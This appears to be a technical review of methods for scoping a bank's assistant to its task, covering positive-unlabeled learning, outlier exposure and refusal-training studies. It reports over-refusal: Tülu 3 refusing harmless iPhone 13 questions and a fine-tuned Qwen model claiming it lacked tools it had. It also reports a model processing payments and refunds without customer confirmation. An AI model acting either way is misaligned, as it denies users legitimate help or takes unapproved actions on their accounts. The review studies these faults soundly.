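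Mansouri and Ben-David quantify how much more data the fewest-logged-requests rule needs when the file of known permitted requests is biased. Let r be the smallest ratio, over all the regions that matter, between a region's share of the file and its share of permitted traffic. The bank needs about 1/r times as many known permitted requests, but no more logged ones. If savings questions are a tenth as common in the file as in permitted traffic, the bank needs a file ten times as large. If they are missing altogether, r is zero and no file is large enough.

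The problem is far worse if the file also contains permitted requests of kinds that never occur in the chat window, such as long formal letters. A boundary that must accept all the letters may also accept off-purpose chat messages. To address this, Mansouri and Ben-David divide the space into small boxes and drop every example in the file whose box contains no logged request. In the worst case, however, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their lower bound for 500 dimensions is on the order of 10⁷⁵ requests, even if a margin of half the width of the space separates the two kinds of request.

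### A log from somewhere else

So far, the log has come from the same traffic that the filter will face. A bank that hasn't launched anything yet might have to borrow a log from another product or from an employee trial. Lee and colleagues ask how much a borrowed log can differ from the traffic the filter will face. They use smoothed analysis, which considers traffic that stays within some limit of a reference source instead of the worst possible traffic.

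If D is the reference and D* the real traffic, the condition is that for every set S of requests,

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ, between 0 and 1, and q, at least 1. With q = 1, this means that no kind of request is more than 1/σ times as common in real traffic as in the reference. If half the reference is real traffic and the other half is junk, σ is one half, whatever the junk is. A higher q lets rare kinds grow by a larger factor.

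Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable, and the number of requests needed from each source grows roughly as d/(εσ)^(2q). Suppose questions about shares make up 0.1 percent of the employees' log and 5 percent of customers' requests. The customers' proportion is 50 times as large, so if q is 1, σ can be at most 0.02. The bound on the number of requests is then at least 2,500 times as high as with a perfect log.

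Picking the rule that covers the fewest logged requests no longer works by itself, because a borrowed log can contain things that real customers never ask. Say the log comes from a general chatbot and 60 percent of it is about programming. If the learner can make only one straight cut, it may use it to exclude programming and let in questions about shares. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the process in rounds. Each round ignores logged requests that earlier rounds have excluded, so a second round could cut off shares. The final filter accepts a request only if every round's boundary accepts it.

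They extend the result to a list of possible reference sources. Only one needs to meet the condition, and the bank doesn't have to know which. It could learn a filter from each of several borrowed logs and accept only requests that every filter accepts.

Under this condition, a kind of request that never occurs in the reference must never occur in real traffic. An employee trial would break the condition if no employee asked for help with homework and some customers did. So would a new button for uploading documents, or a launch in another country, if either brought requests unlike any in the log. The guarantee would then not hold for any value of σ, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Even when the condition is met, the file must still be a random sample of permitted requests from real traffic.

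### When customers change

A bank can replace its log every month, which helps with some changes and not with others. Hammoudeh and Lowd set out three cases.

If only the off-purpose requests change, the old file and a fresh log are enough to retrain the filter. For example, if customers hear that the assistant writes poems, their requests for poems will appear in the new log, where ordinary PU learning can use them. The filter lags behind these changes by the time it takes to collect the log and retrain.

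If the permitted requests change instead, the old file is misleading, and the bank needs both the old log and the new one. Hammoudeh and Lowd first use the file and the old log to identify old requests that were probably off-purpose. They then train again, comparing these negatives with the new log. This can work even if the labeled positives have nothing in common with the new ones, as long as the off-purpose requests still come from the same distribution and the bank knows both class priors.

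This is dangerous for an assistant with a fixed purpose. If the method assumes that off-purpose requests don't change, it has to classify anything new in the log as permitted. In a bank's log, it would treat a sudden wave of requests for poems as a new kind of banking question. Hammoudeh and Lowd had uses such as spam detection in mind, where spammers are the positive class and keep changing their tactics.

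If permitted and off-purpose requests both change in arbitrary ways, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions. A new product on a bank's website could easily change both, because customers would ask how it works, which is permitted, and whether to buy it, which is off-purpose.

### How far from full supervision?

Tests on images show that PU methods can come close to classifiers trained with full labels, given well-chosen settings. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with earlier ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs split into a positive and a negative half. All the methods had 1,000 labeled positives. A classifier trained by treating the unlabeled images as negatives accepted almost nothing and was 50.4 percent accurate. The method of Kiryo and colleagues reached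 72 percent. The best earlier method without extra negatives reached 75.4 percent, 14.3 points below a fully supervised classifier.

The paper's own method got 88.3 percent, only 1.4 points below full supervision. It pulls together the internal representations of images it predicts are in the same class, and limits the influence of pairs that are probably mismatched. But a supervised classifier with the same improvement reached 94.6 percent, so the missing labels still left a gap of about six points. The gap also depends on the measure. On satellite images of disaster areas, the new method's accuracy was within a point of the supervised classifier's, but it was clearly worse at identifying damaged buildings, with an F1 score of 65 against 73.

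Reported results may overstate how well positive-unlabeled learning methods work. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods under the same conditions. No method was best in every case, and some early, simple ones did well. The comparison also exposed two problems with earlier tests.

PU learning is for people who have no labeled negatives, but many researchers had tuned their methods on both positive and negative examples. Wang and colleagues tried choosing the settings with only positive and unlabeled data. Most methods lost only a few points, but one called Holistic-PU fell from 81.8 to 50.2 percent on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, because the chosen settings made it accept nearly everything. A bank would also have to tune its filter with only positive and unlabeled data.

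The other problem is that taking labeled positives out of an unlabeled log leaves it with a smaller share of positives than real traffic has. If 90 percent of requests are permitted, removing half of the permitted ones leaves a log that is only 82 percent permitted. Methods designed for an untouched log then subtract the wrong amount. Putting the labeled examples back raised one basic method's score on CIFAR-10 from 80.2 to 85.9 percent. The bank could make the same mistake by moving every staff-marked request from its log to its file.

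Near requests are likely to be harder than these averages suggest. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that the standard subtraction becomes unstable when the two classes overlap. If they are equally common, even a perfect learner has an error of

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes give to any set of requests. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.2 the lowest possible error is 40 percent, however long the log.

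Overlap in one representation may disappear in another, and some of the instability comes from the method. Gabetni and colleagues sort the unlabeled images gradually. They start with the images nearest to and farthest from the known positives, then work outward through their neighbors. This approach matched fully supervised methods at detecting images that differ from the originals in style or quality. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also tries to correct the estimate for mixtures in which one class is rare and some positives are hard to tell from negatives. A bank's log seems to be a similar mixture.

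Researchers seem to have done very little work on applying PU learning to refusal by language models. The closest is probably *VLMGuard* (2024), which trains a filter on unlabeled user prompts to a model that handles images and text. It assumes that most of these prompts are benign and a few are malicious. It gives each prompt a provisional label based on a score computed from the model's internal activations, then trains a classifier on those labels. But *VLMGuard* detects malicious prompts, not off-purpose ones, so predictions from PU learning about off-purpose requests rest on theory and on experiments with other kinds of data.

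Those predictions are still fairly definite, because a kind of request that never appears in the log is also missing from U, so nothing in the data leads the learner to exclude it. Unlabeled traffic should reduce false acceptances only for the kinds of off-purpose request it already contains, and it should become less useful when users start asking for other things.

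## What do a few negative examples add, and which are worth having?

The bank can write or collect negative examples to prepare for off-purpose requests that its log doesn't contain. The collection will have gaps, so its value depends on how well a model generalizes from the negatives in it to the missing ones.

### Borrowing outliers

Outlier exposure means training a detector with some auxiliary examples of what it should reject. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took these examples from large existing collections, such as Wikipedia articles, and kept them separate from the outliers in the test. Their detector minimizes

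E_in[L(f(x), y)] + λ E_out[L_OE(f(x′))]

L is the classifier's usual loss, averaged over permitted requests x with known subjects y. L_OE is an extra loss, averaged over the auxiliary outliers x′, and λ sets its weight. For a softmax classifier with k known classes, they used

L_OE = −(1/k) Σ log P(class j)

which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The question about shares that got a 94 percent probability of being about account types has a loss of 2.40. If the classifier gave each of its three subjects a probability of one third, the loss would be 1.10. Training on this question therefore pushes the highest probability down towards one third, where a softmax threshold would catch it. The hope is that the same thing happens to off-purpose requests that the classifier never saw.

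Training on negative examples often helped in the tests. One classifier sorted short questions into 50 kinds. When its threshold was low enough to catch 90 percent of unfamiliar texts, it also flagged 43.5 percent of familiar questions. After training with Wikipedia sentences as negative examples, it flagged 0.8 percent at the same catch rate. For a classifier of film reviews, the rate of false flags fell from 74.9 to 27.3 percent. These were small recurrent networks, and negative examples would probably help a pre-trained language model less.

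The method also partly fixed an image model that gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs like those it was trained on. AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8 to 75.8 percent, but catching 95 percent of the house numbers still meant flagging 87 percent of the ordinary photographs.

Some outliers were much more useful than others. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the network memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generator trained to produce borderline cases worked less well than real photographs. Variety helped up to a point. A detector's average precision, roughly the share of its alarms that are right, was 78.5 percent with outliers from ten categories, 85.1 percent with thirty, and 85.3 percent with fifty. The number of images mattered less, since using only 50,000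 from a collection of 80 million barely changed the results.

For text, editing the outliers to look more like the permitted examples also helped. Otherwise the network could learn only an easy cue that separated the two collections. If all the bank's negatives were Wikipedia sentences, its filter might learn only to tell questions from statements, and it would then accept the question about shares.

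### How few are enough?

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that a detector for photographs can be trained with surprisingly few outliers. They treated each of 30 ImageNet categories in turn as the normal one and trained an ordinary classifier to separate its photographs from a few random ones. They then tested whether the classifier could detect photographs from the other 29 categories, none of which appeared among the random photographs. With 64 random photographs, the classifier beat the best earlier detector's AUROC of 85.7 percent.

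*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) later compared the same kind of classifier with a stronger detector, which scored 91.6 percent. The classifier needed about 256 random photographs to beat that score, and reached 97.7 percent with all the available outliers.

Even a single kind of outlier could be enough for a decent detector. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at telling cars from other things in a test that included no beavers.

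Liznerski and colleagues tried training with just one outlier and searched for the images that gave the best and worst results on ten ImageNet categories. The best gave an AUROC of 79.3 percent with a one-class method, which pulls normal images toward a center and pushes outliers away. The worst gave 26.3 percent with an ordinary classifier, far worse than guessing. The search used test results to choose the images, so a bank that lacks off-purpose requests couldn't repeat it. But the range shows how much the choice of negatives matters when there are few of them. With fewer than about 32 random outliers, the one-class method did better than the ordinary classifier on these photographs, which suggests that a bank with a handful of negatives should still use a method that draws a tight boundary.

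### Why a sentence may teach less than a photograph

A photograph contains information at many scales, from the overall layout down to the texture of fur. Ruff and colleagues suspected that this made each outlier unusually informative, and tested the idea by blurring the 64 random photographs. Even slight blurring quickly lowered detection. A one-line request to a bank has no obvious equivalent of fine texture, so a model may well learn less from 64 requests than from 64 photographs.

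The bank's task also resembles the image tests in which outliers helped less. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the usual setup by treating all categories but one as normal, and the detector needed more outliers to spot the remaining one well. The bank's permitted task is similarly varied because it covers cards, PINs and types of account.

Off-purpose requests that closely resemble permitted ones are harder still to detect. On photographs of manufactured goods, where a normal screw and a defective one look almost the same, adding more random photographs of things like cats and trucks made very little difference. Detectors trained with the full collection of random photographs scored about 66 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent for the best specialized method. Poems may be just as little help as negative examples when the detector has to recognize a request for investment advice.

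Pre-training reduces the need for far negatives. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, reached 99.88 percent on the 30 ImageNet categories when given only the name of the normal category. Fine-tuning it with outliers raised this to 99.90 percent. On close-up textures, where the differences are subtler, outliers raised the score from 90.2 to 94.6 percent. If language models behave similarly, the bank should focus on negatives that the model can't already recognize.

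### When negatives make a detector worse

A narrow set of near negatives can be worse than none. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal examples with detectors also trained on one kind of anomaly. They set each detector's threshold for the same target false-alarm rate and measured how many anomalies of each kind it caught.

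In one test, the normal class was pictures of tops. Adding shirts as the known anomaly improved detection of shirts and similar clothes, such as pullovers, but detection of clothes unlike shirts, such as boots, stayed about the same or fell significantly. The effect was larger in data on the misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. Training on one kind of misuse that resembled normal use raised detection of that kind and a closely related kind from almost zero to over 93 percent, while detection of two other kinds dropped by over 50 percent.

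Training on a known anomaly that was unlike the normal class did little harm. When Ye and colleagues used sneakers instead of shirts as the known anomaly, the detector caught at least 80 percent of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results for other clothes hardly changed. Using a mix of shirts and sneakers improved detection of most kinds of anomaly but worsened it for trousers, which were relatively unlike both.

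So the harm occurs when the known negatives are close to the permitted examples and the unseen negatives are unlike the known ones. Ye and colleagues think this is because near negatives force large changes in the score. Suppose the bank's only negatives are questions about shares. These are close to permitted questions about savings, so the filter has to rely heavily on the features that separate them, such as words about markets. A poem about autumn has none of those words, so a filter that would have stopped it before might now let it through.

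This seems to conflict with the finding that outliers work better when they look more like permitted text, but closeness seems to help only when the negatives are varied enough that no single feature distinguishes them all from permitted examples. Hendrycks and colleagues edited a large, varied collection, which removed an easy cue without adding another, while Ye and colleagues trained on a single kind of anomaly, which added one. Liznerski and colleagues also found that the worst single outliers often had colors similar to those of the normal images.

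### The model that refused to discuss the iPhone 13

Language models make the same mistake. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model that the research institute Ai2 built by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for odd behavior and found that Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They searched its training data for the phone's name and found several examples of responses refusing to give technical details about it. These examples were meant to teach the model not to disclose confidential information, but it seems to have learned to refuse questions that mention the iPhone 13.

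Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these examples, so the cause is likely but not proven. They did run that test on a similar fault. About 250 training examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its denials apparently depended on the form of the question, although it often had the facts to answer correctly.

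Retraining the model without the false-premise questions reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding questions of the same form with true premises. Every version still rejected over 90 percent of false premises, probably because the model's earlier training had already covered who invented what. A bank can't count on that, because earlier training won't have taught a model which savings questions the bank wants it to answer.

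A small set of training examples can affect a model's answers on other subjects. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples taught it that Ai2 had made it, yet it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Murray and colleagues tested versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters for three other accidental patterns. Every version had learned them, though the smallest was the most consistently affected. Later reinforcement learning weakened some patterns and strengthened others.

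### The model that refused to use its tools

A tool here is a function in another program that a language model can call, for example to check a calendar. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 21,000 examples of tool use, some their own and most from public collections. The fine-tuned model completed over 99 percent of tasks like those in their own training set.

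The fine-tuned model failed badly on an outside test, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. One part of the test has 400 simple prompts that each need a tool. The original model called a tool every time, but the fine-tuned one answered 374 of the prompts without a call. In 255 of these answers, it wrote that it didn't have access to the tool it had just received.

Kovalenko and Redchych found about 780 conversations in the public data that contained stock refusals, such as statements that the model had no suitable tool. They removed such conversations, limited the number of public examples that began without a tool call, and dropped an arithmetic question of their own that the model was supposed to answer without tools. A model retrained on the cleaned data used a tool on all 400 prompts. Because they made the three changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the fault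 came from the stock refusals.

However, cleaning the data made the model worse at declining to call a tool when none was suitable. Of the 240 such prompts in the same benchmark, the original model declined 213 and the retrained model only 180. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, training on the cleaned data cut the share of correct declines from 81 to 35 percent. The filter had removed useful examples of declining along with the misleading ones.

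Their own test had given no warning of the original fault, because every task in it either needed a tool or was plainly off-topic.

### Near misses

After the cleaning, every public conversation left in the data included a tool call, so the model had no examples of a tool that looked suitable but wasn't. It called a tool that calculates the internal rate of return when someone asked for an external rate, and a mortgage calculator when someone asked about compound interest.

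Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways to restore the model's ability to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve. In one, they removed the necessary tool from a tenth of their own training tasks, so that the right response was to decline. In the other, they replaced 1,500 public examples with near misses, in which the available tools came from the same subject as the request but couldn't serve it.

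| Training data | Failed to call a tool when needed (of 400) | Correctly declined to call a tool (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 213 |
| Uncleaned data | 374 | 230 |
| Cleaned data | 0 | 180 |
| Cleaned data with missing tools | 0 | 180 |
| Cleaned data with near misses | 0 | 215 |

The missing-tool examples made no difference on these 240 prompts, and they lowered the model's correct declines from 74 to 66 percent on a similar set written by users. The near misses brought the model back to its original level on the 240 prompts without making it refuse to use tools. There were more near misses than missing-tool examples, which may account for part of the difference, but a shortage of examples wouldn't explain why the missing-tool examples made the model worse on the users' prompts. The model apparently learned to decline when it saw no relevant tool, and the test prompts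 always included one that looked relevant.

Training directly against refusals was no substitute. Kovalenko and Redchych paired correct tool calls with incorrect stock refusals and trained the model to avoid the refusals. With these pairs alone, its rate of correct declines fell to 36 percent, compared with 77.5 percent after the same amount of training without them. The pairs made the model more likely to call tools, whether or not the tools were suitable.

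Training on the near misses had a side effect. In a simulated shop, the model made 64 payments, cancellations or refunds without asking the customer to confirm, compared with 24 before this training and 7 for the original model. Learning to choose between calling a tool and declining seems to have made it less likely to ask first.

The near misses also relied on the original model's existing judgment. Kovalenko and Redchych ran it on 6,000 candidate requests and drew the 1,500 examples from the 3,831 that it declined. This recovered a judgment that fine-tuning had damaged, but the bank has to specify any boundary that exists only because the bank chose it.

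### Asking where the boundary is

A learner can get negative examples by asking whether particular cases are in scope. These questions are called membership queries. In Valiant's original model, the learner receives positive examples and can also make membership queries, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a boundary that accepts no out-of-scope requests and refuses at most a share ε of permitted ones. If d yes-or-no features describe each request, the number of examples and queries may grow only as a polynomial in d. Without that limit, the learner could ask about all 2^d combinations.

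A single question can replace a great deal of data. Asking whether loans are in scope would show whether the assistant handles cards and loans or cards and investments, which no number of example card questions could show.

In May 2026 Hanneke and colleagues worked out which classes are learnable in this model. The condition is that, for any set of positive examples, a short series of questions can certify the whole set, meaning that every boundary consistent with the answers accepts all the examples. With rectangles, for instance, the learner can ask about the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest examples. Any rectangle that contains these four also contains the others, so four questions are enough for a set of any size.

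They proved that the model is strictly more powerful than learning from positive examples alone, and strictly less powerful than learning from ordinary positive and negative examples. To see why it is less powerful, suppose the assistant may answer everything, or everything except one request that the bank hasn't named. Each "yes" rules out only one candidate for the exception, so with 2^d candidates the learner runs out of questions long before it can be sure. Labeled traffic solves this easily, because an exception that customers often ask about will soon appear with a negative label, and a rare one causes few errors.

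Half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat cut, become learnable with queries if the learner can query any point in the space. It can then close in on the boundary by repeatedly querying a point halfway between a permitted case and an off-purpose one. But half-spaces aren't learnable, even with queries, if the only possible cases are the corners of a cube, where no case lies halfway between two others. Real requests may be more like the corners, since a point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any message a person could write, and the bank's staff couldn't label such a point.

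A language model can write many of the messages that do exist, though. Suppose the bank permits "What savings accounts do you have?" and forbids "Should I put my savings into shares?" The model could write several requests in between:

- How do your two savings accounts differ?
- Which one pays more if I leave the money for a year?
- Which one would suit me better?

Staff could check the middle request first. If it is in scope, they check the last one next, and if not, the first. If a thousand requests were perfectly ordered from permitted to forbidden, ten answers would be enough to find the boundary.

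Real requests vary in more than one way, so staff would have to repeat this in several directions, for example from cards to loans and from travel money to holiday planning. Labels from one direction help little in locating the boundary in another, which is another reason to prefer a few labels from each of many directions to hundreds from one.

The theory assumes that every question already has an answer. The bank may not yet have an answer to the question about which account would suit a customer, but being asked makes it decide.

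A label is more useful when paired with a contrasting one. Murray and colleagues reduced wrong denials by adding true premises in the same form as the false ones, and the near misses worked alongside thousands of examples in which the tool did fit. For the question about shares, the bank could add a permitted request such as "How do I dispute a card payment to a share-dealing site?" The model could then no longer rely on the word "share" alone to decide when to refuse. These experiments support using contrasting examples, but their right answers came from facts or from an existing model, so the argument for having a deployer label borderline requests still rests mainly on theory.

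For a language model trained to do one task, the variety of the negative examples and their closeness to the boundary will therefore probably matter more than their number. Negative examples that are too similar to each other, even if they are close to the boundary, would probably teach the model surface features such as a product name or a form of question. The model would then refuse permitted requests that have those features and answer off-purpose requests that lack them.

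## Does refusal training for one task reach requests it never covered?

Fine-tuning a language model on its permitted task doesn't by itself teach it to refuse other requests. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) sent 500 unrelated instructions to a model fine-tuned to estimate the carbohydrates in meals, and the model often treated them as descriptions of meals. Similarly, a bank's model fine-tuned only on answered questions might treat a request for a poem as a question about cards.

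Trainers therefore add examples of requests to refuse. They can't include every kind, so the model also needs to refuse kinds it never saw in training. Yunis and colleagues tested whether models do this in their study of scoping.

The researchers sorted requests into ten kinds. Eight came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic language, summarizing, filling in missing text, writing stories, continuing dialogues, working out the result of a described function, and answering questions. The other two were GSM8k, a set of math word problems, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as writing a recipe. In each experiment they permitted some kinds, trained the model to refuse others, and left the rest out of training. They usually trained on 2,048 permitted prompts and 2,048 prompts to refuse, then tested the model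 on 256 new prompts of each kind.

### Five ways to make a model refuse

**System prompt.** The prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other four methods also use this prompt.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to permitted requests and on that same sentence for off-purpose ones.

**Preference optimization.** The model sees two replies to each request and learns to prefer one of them. For a permitted request the better reply is the answer, and for an off-purpose request it is the refusal. The method used here, direct preference optimization, minimizes

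−log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ is the worse one, p is a reply's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the prompt, joined the averages from all layers, and trained a two-layer network on the result to predict whether to accept the request. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

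**Circuit breakers.** Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed this method to stop models from producing harmful text. It has two loss terms, one for permitted requests and one for off-purpose requests:

L_accept = ‖r(x) − r₀(x)‖²

L_refuse = max(0, cos(r(x), r₀(x)))

Here r₀(x) is the original model's activations at chosen layers, and r(x) is those of the model in training. The first term penalizes any change in how the model represents a permitted request. The second is 1 if an off-purpose request's activations still point in their original direction, and 0 once they have turned by at least 90 degrees. In their version, Zou and colleagues start training with all the weight on L_refuse and gradually shift weight to the other term until the two are equal.

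Neither term teaches the model to write a refusal. The disrupted activations often make it repeat one word fragment over and over, and Yunis and colleagues counted this output as a refusal. A bank would have to detect it and replace it with a polite message.

### What happened to the unseen requests

In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model was allowed to do six kinds of classification and generation, such as judging sentiment and writing stories. It was trained to refuse mathematics problems and described functions. The training did not include question answering or Alpaca's general requests.

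| Method | Permitted requests refused | Trained off-purpose kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimization | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked well on the kinds of request it covered, but the refusal rate on unseen kinds fell to 28 percent, from 42 percent with the system prompt alone. Training the model to refuse two narrow kinds of request may have led it to accept most others. The size of the drop is uncertain because the averages include only two unseen kinds, and results varied considerably between them. Some of Alpaca's requests also involve writing, so a model permitted to write stories might reasonably accept them.

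The probe refused the most unseen requests but also refused 19 percent of permitted ones. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 are off-purpose and of unseen kinds. At these rates, the probe would serve 18 of the 200 and wrongly refuse 1,862 of the 9,800 permitted requests. The fine-tuned model would serve 144 and wrongly refuse 98. The probe would therefore refuse 14 more permitted requests for each additional off-purpose request it stops. If the bank's main worry is an embarrassing poem, it would probably accept more off-purpose answers and choose the fine-tuned model.

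*Semantic Flip* (2026) found a similar problem with a probe meant to detect questions that a robot can't answer from its camera recordings. The probe caught 89 percent of one kind of unanswerable question and 68 percent of another, though neither kind was in its training data. But it also refused 48 percent of answerable questions, so some of this apparent transfer was a general tendency to refuse.

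Yunis and colleagues then reversed the roles. Mathematics problems and described functions became the permitted tasks, and the researchers trained the model to refuse the six kinds of classification and generation.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Trained off-purpose kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
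| Preference optimization | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

With every trained method, the model refused more unseen requests this time. Seeing six kinds of off-purpose request instead of two may have helped. Mathematics may also be easier to tell apart from everything else. Both changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

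Circuit breakers refused the same number of permitted requests as the model with only the system prompt in both experiments. This makes sense because L_accept preserves the original model's treatment of permitted requests, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning corrected most of these false refusals and improved the answers. In the first experiment, its answers to permitted requests scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for circuit breakers.

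The theory of learning from positive examples predicts that learners with different biases will refuse different unseen requests after the same training. The first experiment fits that prediction, since models trained on the same prompts with different methods refused from 28 to 91 percent of unseen requests. The training method seems to be one source of bias, and the model is probably another, because the methods' success also varied among the three model families tested.

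### How far to trust these numbers

Yunis and colleagues detected refusals by looking for words such as "cannot", "sorry" and "don't" in the first 30 characters of a reply, and for repeated text from circuit breakers. They adjusted these rules until they agreed almost perfectly with human judgment on small samples. The rules could still misclassify other replies, for example by counting "I don't think this reviewer enjoyed the film" as a refusal or by missing the refusal in "I can only help with banking."

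The models had between one and eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Results generally improved with size, so current models may do better, but the experiments don't show by how much.

The public task collections also differ from the requests a bank receives. Each task in Super-NaturalInstructions comes with a written instruction, so a model might recognize the kinds of task it was trained on partly from that wording. A customer asking which shares to buy wouldn't include such an instruction. Hostile prompts made all the methods less reliable, though circuit breakers and probes generally held up better than fine-tuning or a system prompt.

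### More kinds or more examples?

To test the effect of variety, Yunis and colleagues kept the number of off-purpose prompts at 2,048 and spread them over more kinds. Fine-tuned models became much better at refusing unseen requests, even though they saw fewer examples of each kind. Circuit breakers did relatively better when there were few kinds and often got worse as more were added. This may be because it is harder to turn the model's representations of many kinds of request away from their original directions at once.

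When Yunis and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference in March 2026, they recommended fine-tuning if varied negatives are available and said that circuit breakers do well if they aren't. But small changes in the number of training steps or the choice of layers could greatly change the results of circuit breakers, and a bank without examples of unseen requests would find it hard to tell whether it had chosen good settings.

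The number of examples mattered less than their variety. Most methods could work with as few as 128 examples, although some results were noisy. Preference optimization improved steadily with more data, results for circuit breakers fluctuated, and the probe was the most stable. This supports the prediction that a few varied negatives help more than many similar ones, at least for fine-tuning.

Zou and colleagues found a related pattern when they used circuit breakers to train a separate model on each of six categories of harm. How well a model resisted another category of harm depended largely on how close that category was to the one it was trained on. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities transferred better than training on cybercrime.

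Whether refusal training extends to a new request depends on how close the request is to a trained refusal, rather than to the permitted task as in open-set recognition. If the bank has trained its assistant to refuse questions about bonds, the question about shares should therefore become easier to refuse.

### Only news summaries

Yunis and colleagues also tested narrower boundaries, such as permitting summaries of news but no other summaries. The trained methods generally learned the boundary when the training negatives included other kinds of summary. Without those examples, circuit breakers and the probe still did well, but fine-tuning and preference optimization didn't. So refusal can extend to unseen requests very close to the permitted task, but not with every method.

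They then tried using only other summaries as negatives. Circuit breakers now did very poorly at refusing requests unrelated to summarizing, while preference optimization did quite well. Other detectors trained on narrow negatives have failed in a similar way. But when the permitted task was one kind of sentiment analysis and the negatives were other kinds, circuit breakers were among the best methods at refusing unrelated requests. A bank therefore couldn't safely choose a method for its own narrow task from either result alone.

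### Where in the network refusal happens

Yunis and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training with each method. Fine-tuning and preference optimization mainly changed the activations at the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. On unseen kinds of request, all the changes were smaller, but those from circuit breakers were still much larger than the others.

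This matches how often the methods refused unseen requests, though it doesn't prove that the larger changes caused the refusals. We should expect some difference, because circuit breaker training changes activations directly, while fine-tuning only trains the model to produce the right words.

Another experiment suggests that refusal spreads between requests that produce similar activations in the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer falsely. After training on one type of false answer, for which the activations were similar from case to case, the model refused 82 percent of new cases of that type. It refused only 28 percent of cases of another type, for which the activations varied more. Even after training on this second type, it refused only 33 percent of new cases of that type.

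Off-purpose requests are likely to vary widely. A request for a poem about autumn and a question about shares have little in common except that the bank doesn't want its assistant to handle them. The permitted requests have much more in common, so it may be easier for a model to recognize those and refuse the rest.

### Refusing whatever doesn't match

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) first looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing. They combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies, then found the direction that best separated refusals from helpful replies. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

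They therefore added a condition:

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v

Here h is the original activation, v is the refusal direction, and α sets its strength. The number s measures how well h matches a second direction, which represents a topic. The function f compares s with a threshold and equals 1 to turn refusal on or 0 to leave it off. The model refuses requests about the topic if f is 1 above the threshold, and all other requests if f is 1 below it. A bank could in principle find a direction for banking and have its model refuse requests that don't match it.

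To find topic directions, Lee and colleagues rewrote each of 1,300 ordinary instructions in five versions, one each about hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health and crime. Because every topic used the same starting instructions, the topics should be harder to tell apart by irrelevant features, such as the form of the request. They found each topic's direction by comparing 700 of its prompts with 3,500 others.

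The researchers then permitted one topic at a time. Refusal extended to gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which appeared in training. Models refused more reliably when the permitted topic was farther from the others in an embedding. For example, a model permitted to discuss only hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one permitted to give only legal opinions. This supports the prediction from open-set recognition that requests are easier to refuse when they are farther from the permitted task. Banking overlaps with subjects like investment and tax, so it would probably be one of the harder topics to isolate.

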